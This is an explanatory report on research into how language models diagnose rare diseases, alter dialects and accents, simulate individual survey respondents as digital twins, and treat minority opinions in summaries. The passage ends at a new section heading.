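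### Looking the disease up

Models can compensate for missing knowledge by searching medical databases or papers during the diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies of rare diseases, covering 39,529 cases, and found that the first guess was right 43.3% of the time on average. Systems that added searching, several rounds of reasoning or special training averaged 52.5%, compared with 35.4% for language models on their own. Differences between the studies could explain some of this gap, but in all four studies that tested both kinds of system on the same cases, the systems with these additions were more accurate, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

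Searching is especially useful for diseases that weren't in the training data. The small model was right about only 7.0% of unfamiliar diseases, compared with 13.8% for a system that looked up information. On the collection from which Jiang and colleagues took their patients, most language models without search were right 19% to 24% of the time, while a system that searched a database of diseases and their symptoms was right 41.4% of the time.

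A disease's rarity alone doesn't prevent a language model from diagnosing it. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe DeepRare, which combines searching with repeated testing of its own hypotheses. They report that its first guess was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for specialists. Nguyen and colleagues report that its accuracy across seven public collections was about 57%, compared with about 26% for a baseline model. In one comparison, adding patients' genetic data to their symptoms raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 69.1%.

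Accuracy varies greatly with the choice of patients. DeepRare's ranged from 29% on a set of hospital patients to 73% on a set of metabolic diseases. The average for all systems was 52.0% on one widely used collection, in which 29.3% of the diseases are ultra-rare, and 21.7% on another, in which 52.8% are. (Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter definition of ultra-rare, fewer than one person in a million.) Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as being at high risk of bias, mostly because the models might have seen the test cases in training. Eleven of the results came from systems using GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the averages are a poor guide to the best current models.

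Models that search for medical information can still make reasoning errors. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) examined 216 failures of one such system, half on common diseases and half on rare ones. Three physicians judged that the system had settled on a diagnosis without enough evidence in 31 of the 108 rare-disease failures and 24 of the 108 common-disease failures. It had also failed to tell competing diseases apart in about 19 of the rare-disease failures, compared with 12 of the common-disease ones. In those cases, the system needed to weigh the evidence better, and finding more of it might not have helped.

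## What happens to dialects and accents?

Language models often shift dialect toward standard English, and voice programs can do the same to an accent. This moves a person's language toward that of the average speaker. Both can also exaggerate a dialect or accent into a stereotype, which moves the person's language toward a popular image of their group instead.

### How a correction can change the meaning

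Most of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar that more than 30 million people speak. In AAE, "He be working" means that he works regularly, whether or not he is working now. Linguists call this habitual "be". If a model changes the sentence to the standard English "He is working", it means that he is working now. "He is usually working" would be standard and keep the original meaning.

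Other corrections change only the style. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, give the example "I don't never have no problems", which means "I don't ever have any problems" because extra negatives in AAE reinforce the first one instead of canceling it. The standard version keeps the meaning but no longer sounds like the writer.

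### Do models prefer standard English?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in AAE. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into standard English, and a program split both versions into a beginning and an ending. Each model read one of the beginnings and chose which of the two endings continued it best. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, the models could choose "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six chose the standard ending.

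| How often the model chose the standard ending | After a standard beginning | After an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Only Gemma 3 usually matched the writer's dialect in both columns. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 19 points less often after an AAE beginning, but it favored standard English so strongly that it still usually chose that ending. DeepSeek-R1 favored neither ending, whatever the dialect of the beginning.

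The models never edited anyone's writing in this experiment, so it doesn't show how often a writing assistant would change a user's dialect. The endings also differ in more than dialect. People wrote the AAE tweets and Gemini wrote the standard versions, so the models may have favored the standard versions because another model wrote them. Some tweets also contain odd capitals and spellings that aren't features of AAE, such as "Hang Upp".

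The results also depended on where the program cut the sentences. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 60% of the time instead of 40%. According to the paper, the other cuts often left missing or repeated words where the two versions met, which would make models less likely to choose the standard ending for reasons unrelated to dialect. On a separate measure, based on the probability the models gave each ending, they favored standard English overall wherever the cut was.

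Every model preferred standard English most strongly when a sentence had multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody". Dialect also affected whether the models labeled a tweet's mood positive, neutral or negative. Gemini translated the standard versions back into AAE, and the researchers looked at tweets where a model gave both AAE versions the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in standard English.

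### Steering a model toward the writer's dialect

The same paper tried to reduce the preference by steering, which means changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it processes text. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model both versions of 7,000 tweets and record its activations.
2. Subtract the activations for standard English from those for AAE, and average the differences. The result is a direction that represents the change of dialect.
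3. Find the four layers of the model that contribute most to choosing the matching ending.
4. Add some of the dialect direction to the activations in those layers whenever the model runs.

With steering, the models chose AAE endings after AAE beginnings 50% to 66% of the time, an increase of 18 to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on matching examples added only 6 to 12 points, and putting examples in the prompt added 5 to 10. The models still chose standard endings after standard beginnings about as often as before, although Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard text.

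These improvements are better evidence than the absolute levels. Before steering, Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 42.9% of the time in the steering test and 63.4% in the main test. The steering test used a smaller set of tweets from the same collection, which doesn't obviously explain such a large gap.

### Where does the bias enter?

Models also tend to be less accurate on questions written in AAE. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's accuracy on humanities questions fell from 80.4% in standard English to 68.7% in AAE. A language model converted the questions to AAE, so conversion errors could explain part of the drop. Lower accuracy may share a cause with the pull toward standard English, though it isn't itself an example of that pull.

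*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that the accuracy gap persists in newer models, including GPT-5.5, and looked for its cause at each stage of building and running a model. Yang began with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that a model reads. A tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. In pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the African American English (AAE) version averaged 0.07 more tokens per word.

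Only some of the other dialects had this disadvantage. Yang also used sentences that a program had converted from standard English into five dialects. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano versions typically needed more tokens than the originals, while the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer.

To test whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap, Yang made nine models read the questions one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so the way a tokenizer splits a question is probably not the main cause. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, and the experiment can't rule out a lasting effect from that training.

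During training, a model adjusts its parameters to make each text more probable. Yang calculated the adjustments that different texts would cause, without training the models, and compared their directions on a scale where 1 means identical. The AAE and standard versions of the same question scored 0.35, while two unrelated questions in standard English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of a question's characters gave a score of 0.36, about the same as changing its dialect. What a model learns from a text in one dialect may therefore carry over poorly to another.

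The nine models also predicted AAE less well than standard English, giving the actual next token a probability about 43% lower on average (geometric mean). Training on much less AAE would explain this gap, which amounts to a prior that favors standard English.

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training, were less consistent. Yang gave ten of them each question in both dialects, paired with the same correct answer. They tended to score the standard version higher on algorithm problems and the AAE version higher on logic and planning problems, but all the differences were small. When Yang showed them single words without context, words that appeared only in the dialect texts scored higher than words that appeared only in the standard ones.

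In this test the dialect was in the question, so the results don't show how reward models would score an answer written in AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites earlier research which found that reward models score such answers lower. If the people whose ratings train these models prefer familiar wording, that preference could also lower the scores of AAE answers.

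### Too little dialect, or too much

Dunlap and McCoy asked three models from 2024 to write interviews and tweets in AAE, then counted seven grammatical features and compared the counts with those from real interviews and tweets. The table gives the number of interview sentences per 10,000 that contained a feature.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
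| Multiple negatives | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |

The models mostly used too little African American English (AAE) grammar, even though the prompts for tweets asked for AAE by name. But Gemma 2 used "ain't" three times as often as real speakers, and in tweets Llama 3 used it 3.6 times as often. GPT-4o mini almost never used "ain't" in interviews, but in tweets it used habitual "be" twice as often as people did. "Ain't" is probably the best-known feature of the dialect, so overusing it resembles the way image models use wheelchairs to show disability.

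The figures for rare features are uncertain. Dunlap and McCoy report that their program for detecting habitual "be" was 99% accurate on a small test set. But only about 0.3% of the real interview sentences contained this feature, so a program that never detected it would be about 99.7% accurate on those sentences.

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten of each model's interviews and often found stereotyped life stories, with absent fathers, gangs and an escape through basketball. They didn't count how often these subjects come up in the real interviews.

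De Timmerman and colleagues tested whether models would use AAE without being asked to. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and had them write the next turn 50 times for each excerpt. Only 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns contained any of five AAE features, compared with 14% of the 100 real turns.

Gemini recognized these features well. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, it scored up to 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed features and false alarms. But this version used AAE the least, in 5.0% of its turns. The instructions may have contributed, because they summarized in standard English what the next turn should convey, and the models could copy that wording.

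Asking a model to imitate the dialect can cause other problems. De Timmerman and colleagues cite earlier research in which this increased stereotyping. In another study they cite, AAE speakers rated chatbots less favorably the more AAE features the chatbots used.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which ones came from a steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered version 9.8% of the time, with ties in the rest. They also flagged 35.2% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones. A model can therefore be biased toward standard English and still exaggerate a dialect when it does write in it.

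### Accents in synthetic voices and transcripts

*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) studied two voice services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. In one survey, 250 people identified the accents of ready-made voices. Without knowing it, each person heard only voices that the services had labeled with that person's own accent.

| Listeners who agreed with the label | ElevenLabs | Speechify |
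|---|---|---|
| American | 100% | 98% |
| British | 82% | 90% |
| Indian | 12% | 67% |
| African | 10% | 78% |
| Australian | 0% | 81% |

When listeners disagreed with an Indian, African or Australian accent label, they usually heard an American or British accent instead. These disagreements show a pull toward the most common accents in voice technology.

The evidence is more mixed for cloned voices. Michel and colleagues cloned the voices of 26 people and interviewed them about the results. Fifteen felt that Speechify's clone had weakened their accent, removed it or given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs's clones were generally more faithful, but six people found their accent exaggerated or artificial. In a separate survey, listeners compared clones with the original recordings and rated accent accuracy at 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs. The ratings were similar for all five accents,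 so they aren't evidence that Indian or African speakers lose more of their accent than Americans do.

One interviewee avoided a voice assistant's Indian voice because it sounded "extremely typical" and sometimes felt like mockery. Offering a single voice for a whole country can pull speech toward a stereotype instead of toward American English.

Transcription programs can standardize speech too, for example by writing "he's working" when someone said "he be working". De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which habitual "be" made speech recognition less accurate. But word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, counts every wrong, missing or extra word equally, so it doesn't show whether a program standardizes the dialect or mishears it.

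The same problem arises for people who stutter and for people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. A transcript that leaves out repeated sounds and wrong words may make better subtitles, but a speech therapist needs those details to assess the patient. A program that removes them can even get a perfect score if the reference transcript leaves them out too.

### Suggestions that change how people write

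A model can influence people's writing style just by suggesting the next few words. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

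GPT-4o often made suggestions as if the writer were Western. Pizza and sushi were common suggestions for food, and Christmas was a common one for festivals. Once the text contained enough Indian context, the model switched to Indian suggestions, as one would expect if it were updating a prior on evidence. But by then the writer might already have accepted a Western suggestion.

With suggestions, Indian and American texts became more similar, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of this happened because everyone used the same model, and texts within each country also became more alike. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who didn't. Suggestions moved Indian writers toward the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writers toward the Indians' natural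 style by 0.12. The difference between these two shifts is small, and each writer appears in many of the thousands of compared pairs, so the result is less certain than the number of pairs might suggest.

Suggestions also made it harder for a simple program to guess the writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% across all four tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. That 60% is not much better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the people who had suggestions. The emails had no foods or festivals to identify the writer's country, so the suggestions must have affected more than the choice of subject. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change either, because suggestions didn't significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

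Agarwal and colleagues also compared texts on the same subject. One person writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations". This was all true of Diwali, but much of it could describe many other festivals.

### When people want the standard form

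The Indian writers finished 35% faster with suggestions, and some people may gladly accept a more American style in return, especially in a job application or a letter to a foreign company. Five of the people Michel and colleagues interviewed could imagine using a voice clone for work, such as giving a presentation. They liked Speechify's clones because the voices sounded polished and had a weaker accent.

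*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. A setting would give them this choice, but De Timmerman and colleagues object that dialect speakers would then have to ask for something that speakers of standard English get automatically. They would rather developers change the training data so that models adapt to the conversation without instructions.

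Editing and transcription are easier cases than conversation because the person has already supplied the words, so a program can keep "He be working" without imitating anyone. It can fix typing errors, leave the dialect alone and offer a standard version separately.

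## Can a model predict how one particular person will answer?

Language models can often predict which answers are common in a group, but they are much worse at predicting how one person's answer will differ from the average. They predict a person's answer best when they have a detailed record of that person and the new question is closely related to something in it.

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as if it were a person. It may get only a short description, such as an age, a sex and a political party. A digital twin gets a long record of one real person's earlier answers. Companies already sell digital twins, and researchers hope to use them to test questions cheaply or to fill in missing answers.

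### How a digital twin works

Peng and colleagues tested twins made by putting a person's 500-odd earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, into GPT-4.1's prompt, without training the model on them. The answers covered the person's background, personality, reasoning ability and economic choices. The same people took part in 19 new studies, so the researchers could compare each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

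The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also ran the model with less information to see what the record added. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a guess of 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation compares people with each other on the same outcome.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
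|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts about background | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The model could reach 0.080 without knowing anything about a person because some people saw different versions of a question.)

The full record hardly improved accuracy, but it helped the model rank people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4. Twins built only from their backgrounds might both answer 3, while twins built from their full records might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but the twins with full records put the two people in the right order.

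### The parts of an answer

A low correlation could mean that the model misses something lasting about people, or that people answer partly at random. Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations by splitting each answer into parts. Say the average support for some policy is 50 out of 100, and Dana answers 80:

50 (the question's average) + 4 (Dana gives higher answers than most people to everything) + 20 (her lasting view of this policy) + 6 (chance) = 80

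The 4 and the 20 make up her stable deviation from the average. The 6 is noise and would be different if she answered again next month.

Ahn and colleagues measured the stable part using 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question and correlated the deviations from the two occasions, which gave 0.612. Since the two deviations have only the stable part in common, their correlation equals the stable part's share of the variance. So 61.2% of the variation between people was stable and 38.8% was noise, which no model could predict.

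The twins of these people explained 5.3% of the variation, or about an eleventh of what was possible. In the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the share ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%. Though small, the share comes from the individual records. When the researchers matched each twin's answers with a different person from the same study, repeating this 10,000 times, the share in Peng and colleagues' data fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

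Most of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, came from views specific to the question, like Dana's on the policy. The other 6.4 points came from a general tendency to answer high or low. A general description of a person reveals little about question-specific views unless it deals with the same subject. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the model's question-specific predictions explained 13.4% of the variation between people. On 29 questions about other things, they explained 0.4%, although people's answers to those questions were almost as stable.

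### Why the average is hard to beat

Ahn and colleagues also compared the models with a simple method that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the question. This method was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Language model's accuracy (0–100) | Accuracy of the average | Variation between people that the model explained |
|---|---|---|---|
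| 19 new studies of digital twins | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The twins' original survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average has an advantage because it relies on other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a completely new question doesn't have. But the comparison shows that a model can get a good accuracy score without any information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that checked simulated people against the real ones across several questions, and none included this comparison.

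The researchers then tested how well a person's answers could be predicted from their record using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a weighted sum of the facts in the record. In the new studies, ridge regression explained 9.0% of the variation in answers, compared with 4.4% for the language model. In the original survey, it explained 15.4%, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much useful information as the language model extracted.

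Ridge regression also learned from other people's answers to the same question. Those answers could show, for example, that cautious people tend to reject a certain offer, while the language model had to infer this connection without them. Ridge regression still left most of the 61.2% unexplained, and the information needed to explain the rest may not be in the records. A person's own earlier answer to the same question was a much better predictor, recovering 58% of the stable, question-specific part.

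In the 19 studies, four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of the variation, less than GPT-4.1 did.

### Too narrow for a population, too wide for a best guess

The twins' answers vary less than people's real answers, but about three times as much as best guesses should. For a best guess, the standard deviation of the guesses divided by that of the real answers should equal the correlation between the two, which was about 0.2 for these twins. Their median ratio was 0.63. Peng and colleagues, however, concluded that the twins stay too close to the base model, partly because their answers vary so little.

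The cost of the extra spread is easy to calculate. If a model gets the average answer right, its expected squared error, as a multiple of the variance of people's answers, is

1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

where *s* is the spread ratio and *r* is the correlation. With *r* = 0.2:

| Prediction | Spread ratio | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best guess | 0.20 | 0.96 |
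| Spread of the actual twins | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Same predictions, stretched to the human spread | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Predictions are less accurate than the average whenever their spread ratio is more than twice their correlation. This helps explain why the average was more accurate in the comparison above. On this evidence, twins that are 10 points from the average should be only about 3 points from it.

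The twins have the opposite problem when used to simulate a population, because their answers vary too little. A population needs a spread ratio of 1, and at 0.63 it contains too few people with strong or unusual views. Better predictions of individuals could justify more spread. Twins that used the records as well as ridge regression did in the new studies would have a correlation of 0.3 and should have a spread ratio of 0.3. Twins that captured everything stable about a person would reach about 0.78 on both measures, if the original survey's 61.2% applies to other questions.

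Peng and colleagues found that twins were closer to the base model than to their humans, which is also normal. Even an ideal guess based on weak evidence would stay close to the average, while real people would still be far from it. A clearer sign of trouble is that the twins' averages missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only eight to ten people. The twins' answers also tended to show knowledge that people lacked and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. So the twins were shrinking toward a point other than the human average.

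### Restoring the spread doesn't restore the person

Posterior sampling would restore the spread. But if the best guess correlates with the truth at 0.2, the random draws will correlate with it at only 0.2², or 0.04, so Dana's twin would resemble Dana barely more than it resembles anyone else.

The version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on survey answers had a similar problem. Its spread ratio rose from 63% to 93%, but the variation explained by its question-specific predictions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Adding noise to the original predictions until they had the same spread would have multiplied the explained variation by (63/93)², reducing it to about 2.0%. The extra variety from fine-tuning was therefore no better for individual accuracy than noise.

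In the twins' original survey, fine-tuning a smaller model had an even worse effect, reducing the share from 5.7% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning didn't improve either model's predictions of averages. For GPT-4.1, the typical gap between the model's average and people's average grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100.

### People far from the middle

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They then looked separately at people with low, middling and high scores on each of five personality traits. The models generally did best for people near the middle of a trait. For people at either end, they often stayed too close to typical values.

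When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error for openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, was 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Half of the people in the sample scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that assumes everyone is fairly open has a low average error even though it is far off for the least open people.

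The posts often made little difference. Without any posts, GPT-4's error for openness was 0.58, and two of the smaller models had an error of 0.47. More text didn't reliably help either.

Correct shrinkage also produces larger errors at the extremes, so those errors alone don't prove that a model pulls people too far toward the middle. In a second experiment, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of the posts and asked for questionnaire answers that matched. The correct scores left no uncertainty to justify moving toward the average. GPT-4 reproduced the profiles fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, but on many traits the other three models still stayed near typical values at one end of the scale or the other.

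The other three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the results may not apply to current models. Peng and colleagues found a related pattern with GPT-4.1. Its digital twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people at either end of the political spectrum.

### Groups are easier than individuals

Many uses of simulated respondents don't require accurate predictions for each individual. A company testing ten slogans wants to know which one people prefer on average, so shuffling the answers among the simulated people wouldn't change the result.

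The evidence for group predictions is better, though still mixed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicts how demographic groups answer opinion surveys. On unseen questions from survey series it had trained on, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group would have raised that to 5.6%. The model also scored 84% on predicting the direction of differences between groups, with half credit for predicting no difference.

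The Pew Research Center reached a less favorable conclusion when it compared synthetic surveys with its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These errors are signs of stereotyping, with too little variation within groups.

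A model can reproduce a group result correctly and still predict little about the individuals in the group. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12 experiments in which people and their digital twins were split into two groups. In one experiment, the two groups read the same choice worded differently. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect reasonably well. But among people who read the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003.

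The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, but in that experiment the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tested predictions of what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where knowing a person's party should help. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.22.

These correlations limit how many human participants twins can replace. Statisticians can combine a small human sample with many twin answers, but this reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.26, the maximum reduction is 6.8%, so an unlimited number of twins would improve the estimate about as much as adding 7% more people.

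*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends the most caution for individual predictions. It recommends the most confidence for overall distributions, especially when a question has few options and most people choose the same one. The simulations were more reliable on family, politics and religion than on questions about personal experience.

### What does a score of 85% mean?

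The best-known evidence for digital twins comes from long interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered as that person on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The original version of the study reported a score of 85%.

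*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score compares the model's accuracy with how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks later. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 68% of her answers, the score is 68/80, or 85%, even though the model got only 68% right.

The baseline for this score is also high. In a revised version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report how well simpler methods do. Dividing each result by the consistency of people's own answers puts it on roughly the same scale as the 85%.

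| Method | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with background facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so a score of 85% alone doesn't show that a model can tell people apart. In the twins' original survey, Ahn and colleagues found that predicting each question's average scored 92.6% on a similar scale, while the twins scored 89.0%.

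A more informative measure is how far a twin closes the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. A twin with only background facts closes about 5% of the gap, and one with the interview and survey answers closes about 67%. This large improvement comes from information about the individual.

Other results in the revised study also favor the detailed twins. They agreed with their own human on 73% of answers and with a simulation without personal information on 64%, whereas Peng and colleagues had found more agreement with the simulation. The detailed twins' answers still varied too little for a population, but they came much closer, with a spread ratio of 0.87 compared with 0.70 for twins with only background facts.

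The newer model may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, but the questions may too. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten survey questions and clues to about four in ten. The survey answers in the record also covered many of the same subjects as the questions the twins had to answer. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, mostly asked about new situations.

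Park and colleagues found that a person's interview and survey answers didn't help a model predict their choices in economic games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with those answers, 0.27 with background facts alone and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so a better prediction was possible.

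A newer model with a full record can still do poorly on new situations. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to predict choices in two of Peng and colleagues' experiments, about organ donation and green energy. The predictions had correlations of about 0.13 and 0.37 with people's choices. Using them without correction increased the variance of the estimated effects by 36% and 8%.

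## What do summaries do to minority views and exceptions?

A summary has to leave something out, and things that come up only once are easy to omit. An opinion that few people hold can disappear. A finding can lose its qualifications, so that a result from one group of patients seems to apply to everyone. A summary can also replace an unusual detail with the usual one, as when the note of a telephone consultation describes a physical examination. Replacing a detail this way is always an error, but leaving out a rare opinion can be reasonable, depending on what the reader needs.

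### Twenty comments about gloves

Suppose a hospital plans to switch to a new brand of gloves and asks 20 nurses to try them. Seventeen favor the plan, two oppose it because the gloves tear, and one reports an allergic reaction. A manager wants a summary in five sentences, and there are several ways to divide them up:

| Method | Sentences in favor | Sentences against | Sentences on the allergy |
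|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to the comments | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By importance | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If a five-sentence summary of the 20 comments were divided in exact proportion, the supporters would get 4.25 sentences, the opponents 0.5 and the allergy 0.25. Rounding to whole sentences gives the supporters four, the opponents one, because they have the largest fraction left over, and the allergy none. The allergy's share would reach a full sentence only in a summary of 20 sentences, one for every comment. Quoting five comments at random would be proportional on average, but it would leave out the allergy three times out of four.

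Ranking by importance instead puts first the comments that could most change the manager's decision. A single report of an allergic reaction would rank above a seventeenth favorable comment because it might rule out the gloves, while the favorable comment adds almost nothing to the first sixteen.

US law has a similar test. As *DOCKET* (2026) explains, agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, so a comment's importance matters as well as its popularity. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that software could count copies of a form letter to gauge how many people care, without treating each copy as independent technical evidence.

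Summaries may be especially likely to drop reports of personal experience, such as the nurse's allergy. When models wrote comments on proposed rules for *DOCKET*, only 0.8% of their claims described experiences, compared with 5.8% of those in people's comments. The models were writing from scratch, though, and might keep more of these reports when summarizing.

### Do minority opinions keep their share?

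Most researchers have measured proportion or coverage, not importance. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) uses proportion as its standard of fairness. If 70% of a set of tweets lean left and 30% lean right, the summary's sentences should divide the same way, and an even split would count as unfair.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses two metrics based on the probability that a summary covers each document. Equal Coverage measures whether a single summary is equally likely to cover documents from each group. Coverage Parity measures whether the same group consistently gets less coverage across many summaries. A model that favors the left in one summary and the right in the next scores badly on Equal Coverage but can score well on Coverage Parity, because it doesn't consistently favor either side.

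These standards treat one contribution as worth about as much as another. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) made an early argument for them, based partly on the finding that tweets from different social groups were very similar in quality. That argument doesn't apply to the glove comments, because they aren't equally important. Sorting them into "for" and "against" wouldn't help either, since a summary could fill the whole "against" share with comments about torn gloves.

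*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well summaries by a range of models captured each person's opinion. A small model trained on human ratings scored this from 0 to 1. The models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the study's 18 models differed by less than 0.1.

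Some people are wrong about how unusual their opinions are, so the researchers also had a program pick out opinions with unusual content. One person, for example, wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The unusual opinions scored an average of 0.03 lower than other opinions on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap.

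The summaries therefore captured minority opinions less well, but they may still have covered those opinions in proportion to how many people held them. A proportional summary mostly describes the majority's view, so it would also match a typical person's opinion better than an unusual one. Some people who described their own views as minority views also gave vague answers, such as not being sure what tariffs would do, and these are hard for any summary to capture.

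Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on news from sources with different political leanings, and medium-sized models often gave fairer summaries than larger ones.

A fixed format can reserve space for minority opinions. In *Template-based Abstractive Microblog Opinion Summarisation* (2022), people summarized groups of tweets by writing the main story, then the majority opinion, then any minority opinions. *REFER* (2025) instead prompts a model to estimate how common each opinion is, compare a draft summary with these frequencies and revise it to match. That should stop the majority opinion from filling the whole summary. But in the gloves example, it would aim to give the allergy one twentieth of the space, which was too small a share to get it into the five-sentence summary.

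### When a finding loses its limits

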